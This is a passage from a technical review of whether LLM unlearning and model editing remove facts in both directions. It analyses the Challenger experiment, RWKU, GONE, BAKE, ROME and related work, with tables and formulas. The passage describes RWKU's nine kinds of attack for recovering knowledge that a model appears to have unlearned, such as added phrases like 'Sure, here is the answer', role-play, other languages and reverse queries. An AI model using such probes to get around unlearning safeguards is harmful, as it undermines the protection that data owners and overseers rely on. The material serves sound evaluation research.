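Wider damage to the model probably explains the GradDiff result on reverse questions. The model's overall retain score fell by more than half, its general knowledge score fell by 22 points, and it could hardly answer questions with the same form as the forget questions, such as the one about Usain Bolt. A model this damaged will fail many reverse questions whether or not unlearning had any specific effect on them. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell only from 58.0% to 56.8%, so a good MMLU score is weak evidence that a model has escaped this kind of damage.

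General damage doesn't explain the reverse forgetting in JensUn and JensUn++. Both forgot far more in reverse than NPO and PDU, but kept more retained knowledge overall. JensUn++ lost nothing on general knowledge or on questions of the same form.

The last column points to more local damage. The original model correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle that were unrelated to the disaster, but after JensUn or JensUn++ it answered none correctly. When Peleg and colleagues asked for the year of Challenger's first flight, which Llama originally gave as 1983, the JensUn++ model gave its standard refusal. The retain set had no examples that taught the model to keep such facts. Both methods may therefore have taught it to refuse anything that closely resembles the topic, including a question about a shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

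The RMU model also scored zero on the other shuttle facts, yet it kept all 25 reverse answers, so losing the surrounding facts isn't enough by itself to remove the reverse answers. The JensUn++ model could still use the word "Challenger". It correctly answered "HMS Challenger" when asked which Royal Navy ship gave the Challenger Deep its name, and its score on questions that use words from the topic in other contexts stayed at 70%.

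If the model refuses the whole topic, it may still have the link between description and name that it appears to have lost. To refuse a question about the shuttle lost in 1986 but still answer questions about Columbia, the model has to tell the two shuttles apart, and it might use that link to do so. The reverse score can't show whether it does, because it counts only what appears in the output. A separate score for harmless questions whose answer is "Challenger", such as which shuttle first flew in 1983, would help, but the paper doesn't include one.

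### Guessing "Challenger"

The direct questions about the disaster have many different answers, including a number of seconds, a mission code and the names of the crew, but every reverse question has the same answer, the topic itself. A model that outputs "Challenger" whenever a question mentions a shuttle disaster would therefore score 100% on the reverse questions, even if it retained none of the 25 details. Worst-case scoring makes a lucky guess even more likely, since only two space shuttles were ever lost. The judge is also instructed to count an answer as revealed even when wrong answers appear beside it, so "Columbia or Challenger" would get credit.

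The untouched models give good reason to take this seriously. The table shows how many of the 100 facts in all four topics they revealed before any unlearning:

| Untouched model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Reverse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 71 | 74 | 91 | 21 |
| Ministral-3-3B-Instruct | 54 | 60 | 85 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58 | 67 | 82 | 22 |

All three did much better in reverse. Berglund and colleagues found the opposite with celebrities and their parents, as did Calderon and colleagues with facts from Wikipedia. The last column counts facts for which the model could name the topic but could not give the detail in any wording. In many of these cases, the model probably didn't need the detail to recognise the topic, though some models may know a fact only in reverse. The effect looks small for Challenger because Llama already knew 23 of the 25 details,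 leaving only two facts that it could answer in reverse alone. But even a model that knows a detail may not be using it when it answers the reverse question.

Each of SUITE's reverse questions has to describe only one event, which makes extra clues hard to avoid. "The mission carrying seven crew members" could mean Challenger or Columbia, which also had a crew of seven when it was lost. The instructions therefore tell Gemini to add another detail, such as the 73 seconds between Challenger's launch and its breakup. Each added detail makes the question fairer but also gives the model another way to answer it. One example in the judge's instructions asks on which shuttle's final flight Barbara Morgan was the backup for Christa McAuliffe. A model that has never heard of Morgan can still answer if it knows that McAuliffe died on Challenger. Another example asks the model to fill in what dropped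 debris into the Atlantic in 1986, and the year alone is a strong clue. The published instructions for Gemini ask for reverse questions only about an event's defining features, so they don't explain how the reverse questions for the other 20 facts were written or how many of them contain such clues.

The 92% for NPO and PDU shows that after training on direct questions alone, the model still named the disaster when given a description of it. But the model may have kept one strong association between shuttle disasters and Challenger, which the test counted 23 times, so the result doesn't establish that 23 separate facts survived in reverse. The 25 reverse questions are also much less independent of each other than the 25 direct ones, and they provide less evidence than 25 independent questions would.

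Guessing can't explain the low rates, however. The JensUn++ model never named Challenger for 24 of the 25 facts, which is more remarkable if the reverse questions are easy. But this too may be the result of a single change, either a refusal triggered by the topic or the loss of one association, rather than of forgetting 24 facts separately.

A simple control would be to put false details into the reverse questions. If a model also answers "Challenger" when asked which shuttle broke apart 41 seconds after liftoff, then giving that answer when the question has the correct figure, 73 seconds, is weak evidence that it remembers the figure. Peleg and colleagues report no such control. Another option is to use a forget set with many different subjects, so that no single name fits every reverse question.

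### One topic and one small model

All of the direct-only results come from one topic and one model. The topic may matter a great deal. After the same Llama model had unlearned all four topics in turn with NPO, its reverse rate was 0% for Challenger and 80% for the Salem trials, even though the training set included reverse questions. Each fact is worth four percentage points, so the gaps between JensUn, GradDiff and JensUn++ amount to one or two facts and are too small to show which method is better. The gap between 23 facts and three is far too large to dismiss for that reason, but the paper gives only one result for each method and doesn't indicate how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

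The comparison also depends on how aggressively the researchers trained each model, because the results table includes only one model for each of the six methods. Tripling the learning rate for JensUn lowered the direct forget rate from 88% to zero. Roughly doubling it for NPO lowered the direct rate from 16% to 4%, but MMLU fell from 56.7% to 34.7%. The paper has no reverse scores for these other settings on LKF*. NPO might have lost its reverse answers under more aggressive training, perhaps along with most of its general ability, and JensUn might have kept more of them under less aggressive training.

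The judge is a smaller concern. Peleg and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and had 14 people check its verdicts on whether answers were gibberish and which of two answers was better. For the forget questions, they rely on an earlier human check by Singh and colleagues, who used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Direct answers can be hard to judge. For instance, "low temperatures" is acceptable under the instructions where the correct answer is "record-low temperatures". Reverse answers are easier because the output usually either contains "Challenger" or doesn't. The judge's errors could change the results for a few facts in the direct column, but they are unlikely to have produced the difference between the methods.

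It is hard to find a second experiment that unlearns facts in one direction and then compares both directions. Most work on direction, including Coda-Forno and colleagues', teaches models new facts instead of removing old ones. RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, includes reverse questions, but the texts it uses for unlearning are running prose, which can state a fact in either order. Peleg and colleagues also object that RWKU's reverse questions are not tied to specific facts.

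## Do tests on famous people and knowledge graphs agree?

Two other benchmarks include reverse questions, and each covers about 200 subjects, so no single name fits every answer as "Challenger" did. RWKU is about famous people, and GONE takes its facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples. Results on GONE support the finding that reverse answers often survive unlearning on direct questions, though how often depends heavily on the method and the model. Reverse questions also brought back knowledge in RWKU, but that result is much weaker evidence about whether the direction of the question matters.

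### Forgetting a whole person

Jin and colleagues wrote nine kinds of question designed to draw out knowledge that a model appears to have forgotten. Some add a request before the question or a phrase such as "Sure, here is the answer" after it. Others offer several options, switch to another language or ask the model to play an expert. A reverse query gives information related to a person and asks who that person is. For example, after Llama-3-8B-Instruct had unlearned Paris Hilton, Jin and colleagues asked it to name the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton.

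On this model, reverse queries were among the four most effective of the nine kinds of attack, along with added requests, added phrases and multiple choice. The table gives the average overlap (ROUGE-L recall) between the outputs and the correct answers for 100 people, whom the model unlearned one at a time. The "attacks" column averages all nine kinds. Lower scores are better except in the last column, which covers related knowledge that the model should keep.

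| Method | Plain questions | Attacks | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions on related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4% | 77.7% | 85.9% | 85.3% |
| In-context unlearning | 1.9% | 10.3% | 26.2% | 46.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6% | 46.7% | 39.1% | 73.6% |
| DPO | 38.5% | 41.6% | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| NPO | 21.0% | 24.8% | 33.4% | 69.9% |
| Refusal tuning | 13.4% | 22.8% | 72.7% | 45.6% |

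In-context unlearning doesn't change the model's weights, but instructs it to act as if it didn't know the person. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer one response to another, here a made-up biography to a true one. After every method, the attacks recovered more than plain questions did, but the results are averaged over nine kinds of attack, so we can't tell how much the reverse queries contributed.

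The categories also overlap. One example of an added request asks the model to confirm who wrote *Misery* and *The Shining*. The answer is Stephen King, the person to be forgotten, so apart from its polite opening this is a reverse question. A published example of a reverse query asks who wrote *Lord of the Flies*, an early influence on King. The answer is William Golding, whom the model has no reason to forget, so a model that had unlearned King perfectly would still score as leaking. If many questions have such labels, the ranking of the nine kinds is weak evidence about direction.

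Peleg and colleagues object that RWKU's reverse questions are not tied to specific facts, and this matters for the same reason. GPT-4 wrote one question of each kind from a passage about the person, and its instructions did not require the questions to be about the same fact. Testing whether a model has lost the link from Paris Hilton to Conrad Hilton but kept the link back requires a question about each link, and RWKU doesn't supply such pairs.

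### Biographies that contain the name

The forget text makes RWKU even harder to compare with the Challenger experiment. Gradient ascent and NPO train on every token of the biographies the model wrote. One published example includes "Born on September 21, 1947, in Portland, Maine, King grew up in Bangor", and another includes "the master of horror, Stephen King". In both, the details come before the name, so the training also acts on the reverse direction.

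Jin and colleagues also want the model to forget the name. In their example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining*. A correct reverse answer in RWKU may therefore mean only that the training was too weak.

Some of NPO's outputs suggest training damaged the names more than the details. When asked which school Taylor Swift attended in Wyomissing, the model named the right school but said Taylor Lautner had gone there. It replaced Mark Cuban with Mark Zuckerberg, and when asked about Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter, it answered Paris Bennett, a singer from *American Idol*. In each case it kept the first name and changed the surname, as one might expect after training against biographies that repeat the full name. This is nearly the opposite of NPO's result on Challenger, where the model kept the name but lost most of the details.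 However, these are only a few selected outputs, and after gradient ascent the model still answered "Paris Hilton".

Refusal tuning is the closest RWKU comes to training in one direction, because it uses questions instead of biographies. All six published examples about King name him in the question. After this training, the model refused to answer the reverse question about Hilton. Refusal tuning also had the lowest attack score of the methods that change the weights. But the model that had unlearned Taylor Swift also refused to name Zayn Malik's first solo album, and refusal tuning cut the score on questions about related knowledge from 85.3% to 45.6%. The model still filled in most blanks about the person it was meant to forget, so it had probably learned to refuse many kinds of questions, including reverse ones, without losing the facts.

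Later work on RWKU has not settled the matter. In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) have a model try several answers to each question and reward those that contain none of 50 terms linked to the person. On Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, their method lowered the average attack score from 60.1% to 48.1%, while NPO lowered it to 36.9%. They claim robustness to eight of the nine kinds of attack, but reverse queries could be the exception. The reward could discourage reverse answers if the list of terms includes the person's name. However, the training questions come from RWKU's refusal tuning and mostly seem to name the person already, so the model may seldom need to answer with the name.

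### Reverse questions from a knowledge graph

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) come much closer to the Challenger experiment because they train only on direct questions. They take triples from Wikidata, such as a film and its director or a country and its capital. For each triple, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes a direct question, two paraphrases, a reverse question (which they call an inverse probe) and questions that require a chain of facts.

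To get the reverse question, they give DeepSeek-V3 the whole triple and ask for a question of at most 20 words whose only natural answer is the subject. The question may mention the object and describe the subject, but not name the subject. They then remove ambiguous questions and ones the original models can't answer. The final set has 180 direct and 110 reverse questions, plus 144 direct and 102 reverse fill-in-the-blank sentences. GONE also includes common-sense facts from the ConceptNet database, but the main reverse results leave them out because questions such as "What do people use for cutting?" have many correct answers.

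Dahal and colleagues subtract the average ROUGE-L recall from one, so a higher score means more forgetting. The table converts their scores back to the remaining overlap, so lower is better for direct and reverse questions, and higher is better for retained facts. The table omits plain gradient descent, which removed the fewest direct answers on both models.

| Method | Llama-3 8B: direct | Reverse | Retained | Mistral 7B: direct | Reverse | Retained |
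|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.6% | 90.4% | 72.8% | 74.7% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 76.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 1.5% | 67.8% | 83.4% |
| NPO | 36.5% | 79.1% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 27.0% | 71.7% |
| DPO | 37.2% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 16.7% | 40.2% | 72.5% |
| In-context unlearning | 0.0% | 32.1% | 27.3% | 1.9% | 46.8% | 60.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 51.3% | 71.1% | 51.4% | 16.9% | 57.5% | 36.9% |
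| WISE | 67.6% | 55.5% | 59.1% | 24.2% | 30.3% | 22.2% |
| NEDS | 0.0% | 27.5% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 43.8% | 83.9% |

AlphaEdit and WISE are model-editing methods, and NEDS is the method that Dahal and colleagues propose.

Gradient ascent on Mistral is the clearest case of one-directional forgetting, as it removed almost all the direct answers and none of the reverse ones. NPO on Llama also fits the Challenger result, with scores falling 56 points on direct questions and 11 on reverse questions. In all six cases where the direct overlap fell below 2%, the reverse overlap was still at least 27%. The fill-in-the-blank results for the same six cases are similar, with 29% to 60% of the reverse overlap remaining.

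But the same method can have different effects on two models of similar size. NPO removed more than half of the reverse overlap on Mistral. On Llama, gradient ascent weakened both directions slightly and about equally, while WISE weakened the reverse answers more than the direct ones. These results, like JensUn's on Challenger, don't fit the four-word lookup table.

With in-context unlearning, a gap between the two directions can appear without any change to the weights. The model is instructed to refuse anything about the target. A direct question names the target, so the instruction is easy to apply. With a reverse question, the model first has to work out whom or what the question is about to know that it should refuse.

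### How far to trust the reverse scores

A model can't do well on GONE by repeating one name, because the answers are too varied, but GONE's reverse questions can contain extra clues, as the Challenger questions did. Dahal and colleagues chose Wikidata partly because a reversed relation can have a unique answer, as with a country and its capital. Their relations also include citizenship, university and director. Most countries have millions of citizens, so a reverse question about citizenship needs extra details to single out one person.

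A hypothetical reverse question about Einstein might ask which physicist developed relativity and became a Swiss citizen. A model that has unlearned his citizenship can still answer from the clue about relativity. Some of the reverse answers that survived unlearning may have come from such clues, but there is no separate score for questions that contain them.

Scoring by text overlap adds some noise because it can mislead for short answers. The retained score also rose from 72.8% to 93.8% after NPO on Llama, which is odd because the training should not have taught the model those facts. This may be partly because the length or style of its answers changed, which could also have affected the forget scores. The levels of GONE's forget scores are not comparable with SUITE's forget rates, because SUITE uses worst-case scoring and GONE averages over single answers.

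### Protecting the neighbouring facts

NEDS, short for neighborhood-expanded distribution shaping, adds a retain loss on closely related facts to NPO. For each target, it finds candidates near the target in the knowledge graph and picks the ten most similar in meaning. With $r$ as the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, as before, the loss for one target is

$$\log(1+r^\beta)-\lambda\sum_{n\in N}w_n\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)$$

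The first term is NPO's forget loss without its constant factor. The second trains the model on the correct answers $y_n$ to questions $x_n$ about the neighbouring facts $N$, each weighted by $w_n$. If the target is someone's birth year, for instance, the neighbours help the model keep that person's profession. Neither term contains the reverse question.

NEDS narrowed the gap on Llama, where it left 27.5% of the reverse overlap and NPO left 79.1%. On Mistral it did worse than NPO, leaving 43.8% of the overlap to NPO's 27.0%. This may be partly due to the learning rate, which Dahal and colleagues chose separately for each method and model. NEDS used the same rate as NPO on Llama but a fifth of NPO's rate on Mistral, and the lower rate may have left more of the reverse answers intact. A low rate can't fully explain why reverse answers survive, though, because gradient ascent on Mistral used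 the higher rate and kept them all.

Dahal and colleagues conclude that NEDS removes knowledge instead of hiding it, partly because the model never refuses. But a model can hide what it knows by giving wrong answers, and the remaining reverse overlap counts against complete removal. In the same paper, the NEDS version of Llama also still gave the correct direct answers an average probability of 0.79 per token, down from 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with an overlap of zero.

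The direct forgetting score for NEDS on Llama was 1.000 in the main result but 0.062 in a separate robustness test. The lower number could be the overlap that remained, mislabelled as forgetting. But then the same test's score of 0.223 on questions that require a chain of facts would also be remaining overlap, which would conflict with the main result, where none remained on those questions. The NEDS figures therefore need an independent check, though the gap between directions in GONE does not depend on them.

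The three benchmarks differ as follows, with the direct-only Challenger training from LKF* in the last row:

| Benchmark | What the model unlearns | Forget text | Reverse question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU | Everything about a famous person | Mostly biographies by the model itself; questions for refusal tuning | Asks for the person, with no matching direct question | One of the four most effective of nine kinds of attack on Llama-3 8B |
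| GONE | Single facts from Wikidata | Direct questions | Asks for the subject of the same triple, sometimes with a description | 27–68% overlap where direct overlap fell below 2% |
| SUITE, after training on LKF* | 25 facts about one disaster | Direct questions | Asks for the event or shuttle, always Challenger | Forget rate of 4–100%, depending on the method |

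## What happens to the reverse when a fact is edited rather than removed?

Two of the methods in GONE, AlphaEdit and WISE, come from model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. An edit, as *CoME* (2025) defines it, keeps the subject and relation of a fact triple and changes the object. It might, for instance, make a model answer "London" when someone asks for the capital of France. There are two ways to test such an edit in reverse, and they are easy to confuse:

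- "London is the capital of which country?" tests whether the new object leads to the subject. After a consistent edit, the model should answer "France".
- "Paris is the capital of which country?" tests whether the old object still leads to the subject. After a consistent edit, the model should no longer answer "France".

Only the Paris question matches the reverse questions used in unlearning, which also start from the old object. But the main benchmark for reversing edits contains only questions like the London question.

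### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME (rank-one model editing) is a 2022 method that changes a single weight matrix. Each transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network with two weight matrices. For each token, the first matrix helps produce a list of activations $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into an output $Wk$. ROME treats this as a lookup, with $k$ as the key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2023, *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*).

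To move the capital of France to London, ROME first needs the key for France. It runs the model on texts that contain the name after various openings and averages $k$ at the last token of the name, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "London" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "France is a" close to what they were. Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that the key $k_*$ produces the value $v_*$:

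$$\hat W = W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and it helps to limit the effect on other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by any key $k$ shows how strongly the edit affects that key:

$$\hat W k = Wk + a(k)\,(v_*-Wk_*),\qquad a(k)=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the key of France, $a(k)$ is 1 and the edit applies in full. For a key with $a(k)=0.05$, the output moves by only a twentieth as much. The Paris and London questions don't mention France, so their keys probably overlap little with $k_*$. The model should therefore still answer "France" to the Paris question and give the same country as before to the London question. In this respect ROME resembles training in the four-word lookup table, which changed row A but not row B.

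### Reverse questions about the new object

Ma and colleagues tested whether a model can answer the reverse of an edited fact with their benchmark BAKE, which has 7,878 false edits to facts from Wikidata. One part covers 25 relations whose reverse has a single answer, such as "capital of". The model has to complete a reverse statement and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether London is the capital of France. The other part covers 20 relations whose reverse can have many answers. It uses only yes-or-no questions, because an open question such as what Shakespeare wrote has many correct answers and would be a poor test of one edit.

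The scores compare probabilities. A direct edit counts as a success if "London" becomes more likely than "Paris" as the capital of France. The reverse counts as a success if "France" becomes more likely than the country London really belongs to. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, covers nine editing methods. These are its results for Llama-2 7B on the 25 relations:

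| Method | What it changes | Direct | Reverse question | Reverse yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One layer | 97.9% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| MEND | Weights, through a trained helper network | 90.8% | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| ROME | One layer | 99.4% | 0.3% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | Several layers, in the manner of ROME | 99.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
| RECT | Weights, with limits on the size of the update | 98.4% | 1.0% | 37.4% |
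| AlphaEdit | Weights, in directions that spare other knowledge | 99.1% | 0.8% | 37.6% |
| GRACE | Adds a store of edits | 98.1% | 2.5% | 41.9% |
| WISE | Adds a memory module | 99.7% | 3.1% | 43.9% |
| IKE | Nothing; the new fact is in the prompt | 96.3% | 45.8% | 76.5% |

Every method except IKE almost always succeeded on the direct question but almost never on the reverse question. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, IKE scored 35.8% on the reverse question, while the other eight methods scored at most 4.7%. IKE's advantage fits the earlier finding that a model can reverse a fact in its prompt. On Llama-2, IKE still fails on the reverse question more than half the time, perhaps because the prompt has to override a real fact about the new object.

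This test is hard to pass because the desired reverse answer could become a hundred times more likely and still be less likely than the real one. Ma and colleagues checked for such increases in the first version of their paper and found none. In Llama-2, the average log-probability of the desired reverse answer stayed the same or fell after editing.

A method called KN, which changes individual neurons, appeared to do better, with 41.1% on GPT-J's reverse questions. But it scored only 39.0% on the direct ones, up from 22.9% in the untouched model. On Llama-2, where its reverse score was 12.7%, KN lowered the probability of both reverse answers and narrowed the gap between them. Changes like these can move a score based on comparing two answers towards 50%, so KN's reverse score is better evidence of damage than of a consistent edit.

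The higher yes-or-no scores may have little to do with reversal. The question "Is London the capital of France?" contains both names, so the model may be able to use the edited key for France. A model that had become more likely to answer "yes" to any question would also score higher, because the right answer after an edit is always "yes".

### Explanations for the reverse failures, and BIRD

Ma and colleagues suggest that editing methods make a model memorise the new statement without learning what follows from it. They also call gradient updates myopic, as Berglund and colleagues did, because fine-tuning and MEND do worse than ROME and MEMIT on most of the yes-or-no tests. Myopic gradient updates can't explain the results for open reverse questions, where ROME and MEMIT do just as badly. Ma and colleagues add that when a concept's definition is edited, models often fail to learn that the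 old and new definitions exclude each other.

The first version of the paper also proposed a remedy, BIRD, short for bidirectionally inversible relationship modeling. It borrows an idea from word vectors: the vector for "Paris" should lie near the sum of the vectors for "France" and "the capital of". BIRD adds four distances to ROME's loss when it searches for the new value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROME}}+\alpha\left[\mathcal{L}_1+\mathcal{L}_2-\beta(\mathcal{L}_3+\mathcal{L}_4)\right]$$

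$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the distance between London and the sum of France and the forward relation. $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the distance between France and the sum of London and the inverse relation. Minimising both distances links France and London in both directions. $\mathcal{L}_3$ and $\mathcal{L}_4$ are the same distances with Paris in place of London, and the minus sign in front of them makes training increase them.

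BIRD hardly helped with open reverse questions. It scored 0.28% on Llama-2, against 0.26% for ROME in the same version of the paper, and did slightly worse than ROME on two of the four models. It raised the yes-or-no scores by one to three points. BIRD probably helped so little with open questions because it changes the value but still stores it under the subject's key. A question about London doesn't retrieve what is stored under "France", however well the value represents both directions.

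$\mathcal{L}_4$ is the most interesting part of BIRD for unlearning because it is meant to weaken the link from Paris back to France, but BAKE doesn't test whether it does. The "original answer" in BAKE's reverse results is the country London is really in, so those results can't show whether the model still links Paris to France.

### Reverse questions about the old object

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing the old object. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, checks whether other facts change as they should after an edit. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. This test belongs to the logical generalisation category, which has questions about the subject, the old object and the new object.

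The category also includes other inferences, such as that something in a city is also in the city's country, and inverse relations are not scored separately. After ROME edited GPT-J, accuracy on the whole category was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on them. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalisation the most challenging category, though this depends on the method. For MEND on GPT-2, it was the easiest of four categories that Cohen and colleagues compared.

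They also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20.5–27% of these were the model's original answer. In the rest, the model declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. An edit that fails to spread correctly can therefore still disturb related knowledge. But these answers come from all the categories, including many questions that name the edited subject and so use its key. Old reverse answers may not be as fragile.

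*OneEdit* (2024) calls the survival of old knowledge after an edit a "reverse conflict". After an edit about the US presidency, for example, a model may still name Trump when asked who the president is. To address this, OneEdit constructs the inverse of each reversible fact and edits the model with both versions, in effect treating the two directions as two facts.

An old reverse answer isn't always a mistake, however. If an edit changes "Apple developed the iPhone" to "Apple developed Windows", Apple could have developed both, so the model should answer "Apple" when asked who developed either product. A clear test of the reverse question about the old object therefore needs a relation that allows only one object for each subject.

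### When the model can predict in any order

If left-to-right prediction were the only cause of the reverse failures, models that predict in any order should avoid them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) tested this on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. These models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the words on both sides, so they can predict "London" from "France" or "France" from "London".

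To find where these models look up a fact, Guo and colleagues hid both the subject and the object, then restored parts of the model's internal state to see which brought the answer back. In LLaDA, the first attention layer copies information about the relation into the position of the visible name, and the early feed-forward layers use the combined result as a key. If the object is visible instead of the subject, the key forms at the object's position. The key therefore depends on the name, the wording of the relation and the direction of the question.

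A model may be able to answer a reverse question without being able to reach the edited fact. A diffusion model can look up a country from "London", but that lookup doesn't reach an edit written under the key for "France". Guo and colleagues' method, Multi-View Edit, therefore writes the fact in both directions.

The method makes several partly masked versions of a single statement. In the forward versions, it hides the object and sometimes 40% or 70% of the words that express the relation, and in some it also adds other text around the statement. In the reverse versions, it inserts the new object and hides the subject. For each direction, it finds one value that works across all the versions and stores it under the average of their keys in the early feed-forward layers.

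The table shows the results on BAKE. All three kinds of edit succeeded on at least 94% of the direct statements.

| Edit | LLaDA: reverse question | LLaDA: yes-or-no | Dream: reverse question | Dream: yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 30.6% | 20.3% | 18.2% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 38.9% | 20.1% | 32.1% |
| Both directions, relation fully visible | 42.0% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 44.1% |
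| Both directions, relation partly masked in some versions (Multi-View Edit) | 63.2% | 55.6% | 83.6% | 55.8% |

The unedited models already preferred the false reverse answer in about a fifth of cases, so changes from this baseline matter more than the scores themselves. Editing only the forward direction had almost no effect on the reverse questions. But it raised the yes-or-no scores by 8 and 14 points, which supports the suspicion that the yes-or-no questions partly test the forward edit.

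Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly each question activates an edit, using the same quantity as $a(k)$ above. On reverse questions to LLaDA, it averaged 0.08 after a forward edit, 0.56 after an edit in both directions and 0.61 with Multi-View Edit. On paraphrases of the direct question, it was 0.61–0.62 after all three kinds of edit.

These results are compatible with those of Lv and colleagues and Kitouni and colleagues, who found that training with hidden tokens largely overcame the reversal curse. That training can hide either name, so it teaches both directions, whereas a forward edit hides only the object. Being able to predict in either order doesn't make a change in one direction carry over to the other. However, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that edits do reach the reverse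 when the model represents relations in a particular way.

### From replacing an answer to removing one

The low scores on BAKE show that edits rarely create a new link from London to France, which is the same reversal curse seen when models learn facts. The scores do not estimate how often old reverse answers survive unlearning. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues measured whether the old link from Paris to France disappears.

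The account of keys and values partly applies to unlearning. If unlearning changed only what the model retrieves under the subject's key, the old reverse answer should survive, because the reverse question doesn't use that key. This could explain the effect of NPO and PDU on the Challenger facts, but not that of JensUn. Most unlearning methods train on many questions over many steps, and nothing confines their changes to one key.

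The replacement answer may also limit how far an edit spreads. "London" fits a question about the capital of France and few others, whereas a refusal fits any question about a topic. Results from edits may therefore understate how much unlearning affects reverse knowledge.

A method's failure to create the new reverse link (the London question) is a poor guide to what it does to the old one (the Paris question). WISE rarely created the new link on BAKE, but in GONE it cut overlap with the old reverse answers by more than a third with both models. This comparison is limited because the models and benchmarks differ, and WISE also damaged facts it was supposed to keep in GONE.

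## How do language models store the two directions of a relation?

ROME stores an edit under the key for France, and the edit doesn't change the answer to a question about London. This suggests that a model stores each direction of a fact separately. But JensUn trained only on direct questions about Challenger and still removed most of the reverse answers, which is easier to explain if the two directions have something in common.

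According to the separate-entry hypothesis, a model that knows a fact in both directions has stored it twice. One entry leads from "Challenger" to "73 seconds", and the other from "73 seconds" to "Challenger", so training can add, change or remove one without affecting the other. According to the shared-representation hypothesis, the model stores a single link between the two and uses it to answer questions in either direction, so anything that weakens the link weakens both answers.

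Theoretical work on recall often assumes that a model stores the two directions of a relation separately. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats knowledge as a function that assigns an answer to each pair of subject and relation, and shows that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts proportional to its number of parameters. The function works in only one direction, so to answer the reverse question, the model would need another pair with the original answer as its subject. Storing a fact in both directions would therefore take as much space as storing two facts.

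### One score for both directions

Kim and colleagues use a formula that makes the shared-representation hypothesis precise. It represents the subject and object as vectors $s$ and $o$ and the relation as a matrix $M_r$, and gives each possible fact a score:

$$f_r(s,o)=s^\top M_r\,o$$

The score is called bilinear because it is linear in each of the two vectors. To answer a direct question, the model keeps $s$ fixed and selects the object with the highest score; for a reverse question, it keeps $o$ fixed and selects the subject. The inverse relation doesn't need a separate matrix, because $s^\top M_r\,o=o^\top M_r^\top s$. If $M_r$ represents "parent of", its transpose $M_r^\top$ represents "child of".

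For a small example, take two shuttles and the time from launch to break-up. Let Challenger be $(1,0)$ and Columbia $(0,1)$, and let "73 seconds" be $(1,0)$ and "16 days" $(0,1)$. With these vectors, the scores are simply the entries of the matrix:

| | 73 seconds | 16 days |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 3 | 0 |
| Columbia | 0 | 3 |

A direct question compares the scores in a row, and a reverse question compares the scores in a column. After a softmax, "73 seconds" has a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^0)$, or 95.3%, when the question names Challenger. Challenger has the same probability when the question gives the 73 seconds. Now lower the top-left score and leave the others alone:

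| Score of (Challenger, 73 seconds) | "73 seconds" given Challenger | Challenger given "73 seconds" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Both directions fall together, whereas in the four-word lookup table each order had its own row and the reverse answer stayed at 94.8%.

Even with a shared matrix, the probability of the correct answer can fall by different amounts in the two directions. Gradient ascent on the direct question lowers the score of "73 seconds" in Challenger's row and raises the score of "16 days" by the same amount. When each score has changed by 3, the probability of the direct answer has fallen to 4.7%, but that of the reverse answer has fallen only to 50%, because the raised score is outside the "73 seconds" column that the reverse question uses. The raised score also reduces the probability of Columbia given "16 days" from 95.3%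 to 50%.

### How a model gets from subject to object

Researchers study how a model recalls a fact by changing parts of its computation and seeing how the answer changes. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The first run is normal, with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which makes the right answer less likely. In the third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the normal run. If this makes the right answer likely again, that state probably carries the fact.

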